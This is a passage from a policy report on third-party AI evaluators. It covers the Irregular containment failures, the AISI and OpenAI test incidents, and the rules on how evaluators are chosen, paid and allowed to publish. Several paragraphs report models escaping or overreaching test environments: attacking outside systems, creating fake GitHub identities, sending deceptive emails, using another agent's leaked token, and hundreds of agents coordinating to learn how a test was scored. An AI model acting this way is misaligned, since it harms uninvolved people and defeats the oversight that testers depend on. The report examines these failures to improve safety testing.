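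Irregular's silence also served its commercial interests, because a client might resent a supplier that revealed its incident first. An outsider can't tell whether the firm kept quiet for this reason, because of a contract, or because it didn't yet know enough. If Irregular had been required to report incidents confidentially to a regulator or government institute, a body with no stake in its future contracts would at least have known the full number.

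### What the contracts are known to require

If Irregular's contract with OpenAI includes the confidentiality and approval terms that OpenAI has made public, the firm could not have published OpenAI's results or transcripts on its own. It is less clear whether those terms would also stop it from saying how many clients were affected. The corresponding terms for its work for Anthropic, Meta and Google are not public.

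Even less is known about any duty to report incidents. After the incident, OpenAI promised to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" with its testers, and Irregular called for rules on sharing transcripts to be agreed before anything goes wrong. Both statements suggest that the existing contracts did not cover incidents in enough detail. No known contract term required Irregular to inform the public.

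The British government's standard terms require suppliers to report conflicts of interest, but the last of Irregular's known contracts with DSIT ended in June 2025, before any of the known incidents. If DSIT hires the firm again, it could add a special term requiring Irregular to report any failure in another client's environment that might affect its work for AISI. The term would have to override the confidentiality that other clients expect, so Irregular would need those clients to agree to it beforehand.

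### Four developers and one supplier

In *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Semafor noted how many leading developers trusted the same start-up. That concentration allowed a fault at one small company to cause an incident at four of the largest developers. It may also have made the fault harder to notice, because each developer could examine only its own transcripts, in which attacks on real systems were rare. Irregular put the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Only Irregular could see all its clients' tests, and it found nothing before Anthropic contacted it.

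One advantage of a shared supplier is that it can warn all its clients at once in an emergency. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. If each developer had used a different firm, Anthropic's discovery might not have helped the others, or they might never have had the problem.

Using a second supplier would reduce the damage from a single fault, but a developer would still have to check both. It would be more useful to have someone other than the company that built an environment also confirm that it is sealed. Before testing a model there, the developer could try to reach the internet from inside the environment, or pay another security firm to try. This check requires no judgement about a model's abilities and the result is easy to verify, so conflicts of interest would affect it less than most evaluation work.

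### Failures without Irregular

Containment also failed that summer in two incidents that did not involve Irregular. On 25 July, AISI began an evaluation in which it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It told the models to break into three connected simulated networks and named several systems that were off limits, but gave them no explicit rules for using the internet.

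AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to real people. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that Anthropic's agent had left in public. AISI found no resulting harm, and worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users the models had contacted.

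OpenAI's own failure came earlier in July. It was testing models in an environment it intended to be isolated, with the safeguards of its released models switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research reported on the incident in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It judged that they attacked mainly to work out how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was less important.

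| | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tester intend internet access? | No, according to Irregular and its clients | Yes | No |
| How did models reach outside systems? | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through permitted access, used beyond the task | Through a previously unknown software flaw |
| Who linked the activity to the tests? | Anthropic, from old transcripts | AISI's security monitoring | OpenAI |
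| How long did it take? | More than five months for the earliest case | Three days from the start of the evaluation | About a week |

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) classes AISI's case as a failure of authorisation and warns against confusing it with an escape. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A better-sealed environment would have prevented the attacks from Irregular's tests. OpenAI had intended to seal its environment and needed a stronger seal. AISI had chosen to leave its environment open, so it needed clearer rules and closer supervision.

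AISI earns nothing from developers for its tests, yet it lost control of the models, so independence from developers doesn't guarantee safe testing. In all three cases, the tester had switched off or reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do, and then relied too heavily on the environment or the instructions to contain them. This shared weakness doesn't excuse Irregular, whose fault was the easiest to prevent. A security firm can check whether a network is connected to the internet, whereas a developer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

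Irregular and AISI differed most clearly in what they disclosed. A week after discovering the problem, AISI published the number of actions, the models involved and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. This fits the idea that an evaluator with no paying clients to protect can be more open, but it's weak evidence on its own, because AISI had one incident to explain while Irregular had to deal with several clients and their victims. AISI wasn't immediately open with everyone, either. It detected the activity on 28 July but told OpenAI only on 3 August, the day before it published.

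### Consequences by late 2026

The failures do not appear to have hurt Irregular's business much. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the firm, and the investment under negotiation in September would more than triple its 2025 valuation. Bloomberg's November article on the firm mentioned no lost contract, lawsuit or official inquiry. That month OpenAI chose four outside evaluators for long-term access, and Irregular was not among them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreement mostly covered alignment and monitoring, so Irregular's absence is weak evidence of whether OpenAI still wants it to test hacking ability.

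It is not publicly known whether any of the victims will seek compensation. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin when he asked in August about possible legal action and contact with the police. The Record noted that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. A victim might struggle to decide whom to sue, because Irregular ran the environment, a developer supplied the model and wrote at least some of its instructions, and nobody intended the attack. The contracts between them may settle who pays, but the victim never agreed to them. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face incident, in which Irregular had no part.

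Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them by the end of August under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Ask the model to look for a way out of the environment, under close human supervision, before using it for tests.
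- Confirm that each task can be solved, since a model with a broken task may look for a solution elsewhere.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor each run live, and stop it if the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do.

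These practices address most of the known faults at Irregular. They don't specify whom a tester should inform after an incident or how soon, so they would not have settled the dispute over disclosure. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, which reflects a view that contractors are only part of the problem. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic plans to work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

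Testers still oppose sealing every test. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and AISI has made a similar case. A tester could meet part of that need by copying common software and websites into the sealed environment. However, a model might need something the tester did not predict, so a completely sealed test may still underestimate what an attacker could do.

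AISI also paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It described these changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, when it was ready to resume most of the work. On 23 October, AISI published an examination of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

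These reforms were a response to AISI's own incident, not a judgement on Irregular. AISI usually runs the tests itself and can check the connection, which already gives it some protection from a fault like Irregular's. But this arrangement also means that AISI can't rely on a contractor to notice when a model goes too far.

METR's investigation could answer some of the remaining questions about Irregular. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts, and to let employees share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks that the two can extend. This should help METR judge the models' behaviour and Anthropic's oversight. METR would probably also need Irregular's network settings and messages with clients to establish why the connection was open for so long, and Anthropic may not be able to provide these in full.

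## 2025 to late 2026: rules on who may evaluate, who chooses them and who pays

Between July 2025 and September 2026, the European Union, Illinois, California and the White House each set terms for outside evaluators of AI. All four let developers choose their evaluators, and none prohibits developers from paying them, although the same arrangement made pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable. The terms differ mainly in which ties they forbid evaluators to have and who may read the results.

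| Instrument | Who qualifies | Conflicts barred | Who selects | Who pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Experienced evaluators with expertise in the risk and sound information security | Financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | Developer | Not specified | Summaries in some cases; the AI Office gets a fuller report |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Auditors with proven competence and access to experts on frontier models | A financial interest of either party in the other; pay that depends on results | Developer | Developer | A summary and a redacted report |
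| California SB 813, voluntary, criteria due by 2028 | Auditors that the state designates as experts | Operational or management dependence; pay that depends on results | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer may pay | No findings about particular models |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Registered auditors | Interests likely to impair independence; self-review; some recent employment | Not specified | Not specified, but reasonable pay is allowed | The auditor's registration, not its findings |
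| White House accord, voluntary | Anyone "independent", which the accord does not define | None named | Developer | Not specified | Nothing required |

### The European code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

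Under that chapter, outside evaluators must test the most advanced models, as must the developer's own staff. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The exception for failed searches makes sense in a small market, but a developer could also use it after offering terms that good evaluators would refuse.

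The code's definition of independence is the strictest of the five. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. "Dependence" presumably means more than receiving a fee, but the code sets no share of revenue above which an evaluator counts as dependent. A security firm that earned a third of its income from OpenAI might or might not qualify, and OpenAI would be the first to decide.

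The code also addresses the risk of tasks leaking, which worried DSIT when it barred its suppliers from trying them out on models with logging. Developers may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's exchanges with the model during a test unless the evaluator expressly agrees. This formally protects private tasks, but an evaluator would find it hard to check what the developer had kept.

Developers must send the AI Office a report on each model. They must include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why there were none. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines.

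### Illinois: a compulsory audit of the developer's promises

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

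The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor checks once a year whether the developer has met these duties, which is a different job from the tests that security firms run. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

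The framework must describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the law's independence rules apply only to the annual auditor. An auditor with no ties to the developer could therefore be reading test results from a security firm that gets half its revenue from that developer. The auditor could point this out, but the law doesn't specifically require it to.

Even for the auditor, the ban on conflicts is narrow. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make payment depend on the results. An auditor's shares in the developer would clearly count as a financial interest, but Sequoia's stakes in both Irregular and Anthropic probably would not, because they would not give either company a stake in the other. The law also does not expressly bar an auditor from auditing its own work, and it sets no limit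 on how much of the auditor's income may come from one client.

Disclosure makes up for some of this. The auditor's report must name the staff who worked on the audit, describe any conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor managed them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may remove text only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer decides which text qualifies, but must generally describe what it removed and why.

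State officials receive the same redacted copy. DLA Piper notes that they have no explicit right to the full report. But the law exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. Without the full report, officials can't easily tell whether a developer has hidden a finding by claiming it is a trade secret.

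According to The X Radio, legislators addressed concerns from Anthropic and others with amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company information. A developer knows better than most what an auditor would need to see, but it has a conflict of interest when advising on this.

Other American rules are weaker or unfinished. California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verifiers. In Congress, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have the federal government license private verifiers and require large developers to hire them, according to DLA Piper.

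### California: a voluntary label and a compulsory register

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the designation "independent verification organization" for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register with the state.

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. In an early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models as acceptably safe. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

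Legislators removed that presumption. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. No developer has to hire a designated organisation. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria and procedures for suspending an organisation, including over conflicts of interest that impair the organisation's independence, by 1 January 2028.

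The agency must consider whether an applicant is free of "operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses. The wording is close to the European code's but leaves out financial dependence. SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates, provided that it doesn't depend on the outcome, and requires the agency to consider how applicants keep financial ties from affecting their judgement. Designated organisations must report every year any funding changes that bear on their independence. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework", which is fair, though the law doesn't require companies to be assessed.

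AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict rules of the five instruments. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate systems or controls that it materially designed, developed or operated for that company;
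- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
- let its staff seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can join the company as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the list above.

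AB 1405 has two large gaps. It covers only audits that assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a security firm that only tests a developer's model by attacking it may not need to register. The auditor also gives its report to the company it audited, and the bill does not require the company to publish it. But the report must list anything the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in its access.

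The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the bill was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards, and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. A supporter replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could build the same confidence in AI. The Chamber's argument is reasonable when applied to competence, since the state can't identify a bad audit without some idea of a good one. It is weaker against the conflict rules, because officials don't need a standard for measuring a model's abilities to find out whether an auditor designed what it is auditing.

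### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal duties. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

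The accord calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This assessor must check whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and it reports to the board committee. The accord does not define independence, bar conflicts of interest or require anyone to publish the findings. It also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

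The board committee is the most useful part for an evaluator. A security firm that normally reports to the team building the model would have someone else in the company to report to. But a committee can have conflicts of interest too, as Zico Kolter's positions at both OpenAI and Gray Swan show.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter requirements for auditors. But the accord doesn't specify who will audit them, so a company could hire almost anyone, call them independent and still keep its promise.

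### What evaluators ask of one another

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include the non-profits METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency. A shared minimum makes it easier for evaluators to refuse bad terms, because one that refuses alone may lose the work to a rival. But the standard binds only those who adopt it, so a developer can still hire an evaluator that hasn't.

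The forum's test concerns the conditions of a particular engagement. Brundage and colleagues look at the auditor's wider finances as well, including its shareholdings and how much of its revenue comes from the client. Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. He and his co-authors also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

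- **Level 1** resembles the better outside testing of today. The audit lasts a limited time, and the auditor has limited access and mostly has to trust what the developer provides.
- **Levels 2 and 3** give the auditor progressively more non-public information and more ways to check the developer's claims.
- **Level 4** would let an auditor detect deliberate deception by the developer, with enough certainty to support an international treaty.

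They recommend level 1 now for frontier developers generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An assurance level mainly reflects what the auditor could see and verify, so it is not a grade for independence.

Other proposals followed in the autumn of 2026, when developers began inviting evaluators to work inside their companies. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with a developer they assess. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. The letter's rule would exclude many security firms, because they sell developers several services at once, but a firm with some conflicts could still meet METR's conditions and let readers judge the result.

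### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, with its subsidiary Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. The open letter opposed this sort of tie. If California's conflict rules applied, Anthropic would have to argue that a joint business could not reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's independence. Under the Illinois law, Accenture's eligibility would depend on whether a joint business counts as a financial interest in the other party.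 Neither law applies yet, and an embedded evaluator may not be an auditor under either.

METR's arrangement, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

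Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the middle tier will get less information but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest tier for now. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "embedded evaluator" alone whether an evaluator was free to criticise the model.

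Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may have a similar level of access, but Anthropic chose METR and has committed only to a short, renewable period, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Under Apollo's terms, which are the best known, six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. They will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but cannot ask them to remove a finding because it is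 unfavourable.

Apollo faces an unusual restriction: it can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. The rule prevents one employee's mistake or grievance from becoming a published finding. It also gives OpenAI some control over the information that is hardest to get any other way, such as whether managers overruled a warning.

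The commentator thezvi praised the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI gives each evaluator the internal resources needed for its assessment, which is less than an employee could see. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less than Altman promised.

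Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as the contracts. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator working in the company's offices would learn less from frightened staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

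### Four models of selection and payment

**Developer-paid firms with disclosure.** This is the usual arrangement today, and Illinois has chosen it for its audits. Its supporters argue, as the firms do, that it gives experienced testers early access and that developers want accurate results. They add that readers can take the financial tie into account if developers disclose what they pay.

Critics answer that disclosure doesn't remove a firm's incentive to please its client. A reader who learns that a firm earned 30% of its revenue from OpenAI can't calculate how much to discount its report. Supporters can fairly reply that a developer, unlike a polluting plant in Gujarat, has its own reasons to want accurate findings, but that is a better reason to trust the firm's private report to the developer than the published one.

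**Licensed private verifiers.** Under this model, elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable and license private organisations to check that developers stay within that limit. The verifiers would compete to find better and cheaper methods, so rules could keep up with the technology without the government hiring every expert itself. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the non-profit Fathom, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield are among the model's leading advocates. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill.

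The main danger is that verifiers would compete by being lenient, as rating agencies could when issuers shopped for ratings. Advocates reply that a verifier would not risk its licence to please one client, since losing the licence would end all its business. In DeAngelo's terms, the threat of losing a licence increases what a verifier would lose if exposed but does not make exposure more likely, so it may not deter a favour that would probably never come to light. The licensing body would therefore have to repeat some of the tests, and it would need many of the experts the model was meant to spare it from hiring.

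A government testing institute earns no fees from developers, can use secret intelligence about real attackers, and answers to elected politicians. AISI has found weaknesses in leading models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

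Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* objected that building testing facilities inside government would be slow, costly and unlikely to meet demand. Scale had an interest in saying so, because it was becoming the first outside company authorised to test models on behalf of the US AI Safety Institute. A government that contracts out its tests also has to keep checking who owns the contractor, as Scale's own history shows. Scale mainly sold training data to AI developers, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* noted in February 2025. Four months later Meta, a developer, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive.

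Secrecy is the more serious objection, because a government may hide its findings for its own reasons. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups urged Trump to publish the confidential framework for federal reviews of frontier models. Supporters of government testing can reply that an institute could publish its procedures and delay only the dangerous details, and that AISI already publishes many of its results. But officials would decide whether to publish, and a government that wanted to use a model itself might prefer to withhold the findings.

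**Evaluators assigned and paid from a pooled fund.** Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluator for each model from a list of qualified candidates. Supporters value this option because a developer could not reward a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. It is the closest option to the system that worked in Gujarat, but none of the five instruments adopts it.

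The money would not be hard to raise. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on a developer at the Illinois revenue threshold would bring in $500,000 a year, roughly what DSIT paid Trail of Bits for six weeks of work in 2023. The leading developers earn many times more than the threshold.

Trust would be harder to secure, because a developer may not want to hand an unreleased model to a company it didn't choose. So few evaluators are qualified that random selection could also send the wrong specialist or one that advises a competitor. The fund could let a developer reject an evaluator for a stated security reason or a conflict of interest before selecting another at random. It could also keep separate lists of evaluators for hacking, biology and other subjects. Developers might still reject strict evaluators on a pretext, so someone would have to review their reasons, and participation would probably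 have to be compulsory.

### One safeguard failure under each model

Suppose a security firm is testing a model that can break into well-defended networks. Two weeks before release, the firm finds a simple way to make the model ignore its safeguards. Fixing the flaw properly would take a month.

If the developer hired the firm, the developer hears of the problem first and may be the only one to hear of it before release. It alone decides whether to delay the release. Under terms like those OpenAI has published, the firm could not warn the public without the developer's written approval. If the developer follows the White House accord and the firm is serving as its outside evaluator, the board committee should also hear of the problem and has a duty to see that the company fixes it. The accord does not require this to happen before release.

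The law gives outsiders only a little more. The Illinois law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a flaw found in a test would not normally qualify, because nobody has yet suffered harm. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, though it could redact details that would help attackers. It may not make materially misleading statements about the assessments or results. In Europe, a developer that follows the code would normally have to tell the AI Office about such a flaw by the time of release, and the Commission could then ask it to restrict or withdraw the model.

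An embedded evaluator with the rights METR has at Anthropic could publish its own judgement that the developer had released a model with a serious weakness it had not fixed, though it could not stop the release. The developer would know this beforehand and might delay the release. Under its present terms, SecureBio would need permission to publish such a judgement.

A licensed verifier would also tell the developer first. Under SB 813 as enacted in California, the verifier has no duty to tell the state about a particular flaw and no power over the release. The early version would have let the verifier withhold or withdraw its certificate. The developer could still have released the model, but without the protection in court if someone used the flaw to cause damage, so its lawyers might have argued for a delay. A full licensing system could make release without a certificate illegal. The developer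 would have little time in two weeks to find a more lenient verifier, but it could look for one before its next model.

If the firm worked for a government institute, officials would learn of the flaw no later than the developer. With 30 days of access, testers would have had 16 days to find it. Officials could also warn banks or power companies, which the developer might hesitate to do. In Britain and the United States, however, the institutes test under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release themselves. They would have to persuade the developer, which may be easier for a government than for a small supplier. The institute, not the firm, would decide what to publish, within any limits it had agreed with the developer.

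Nobody has yet written the rules that would determine who learns of a finding and who may publish it under a pooled fund. The fund could require the firm to send its finding to the developer and the fund on the same day, and allow the firm to publish after a fixed period for repairs. The firm would have little financial reason to soften the report, since the developer could not cancel the firm's next job. The fund could not delay the model's release unless a law required its approval or a regulator could act on the report.
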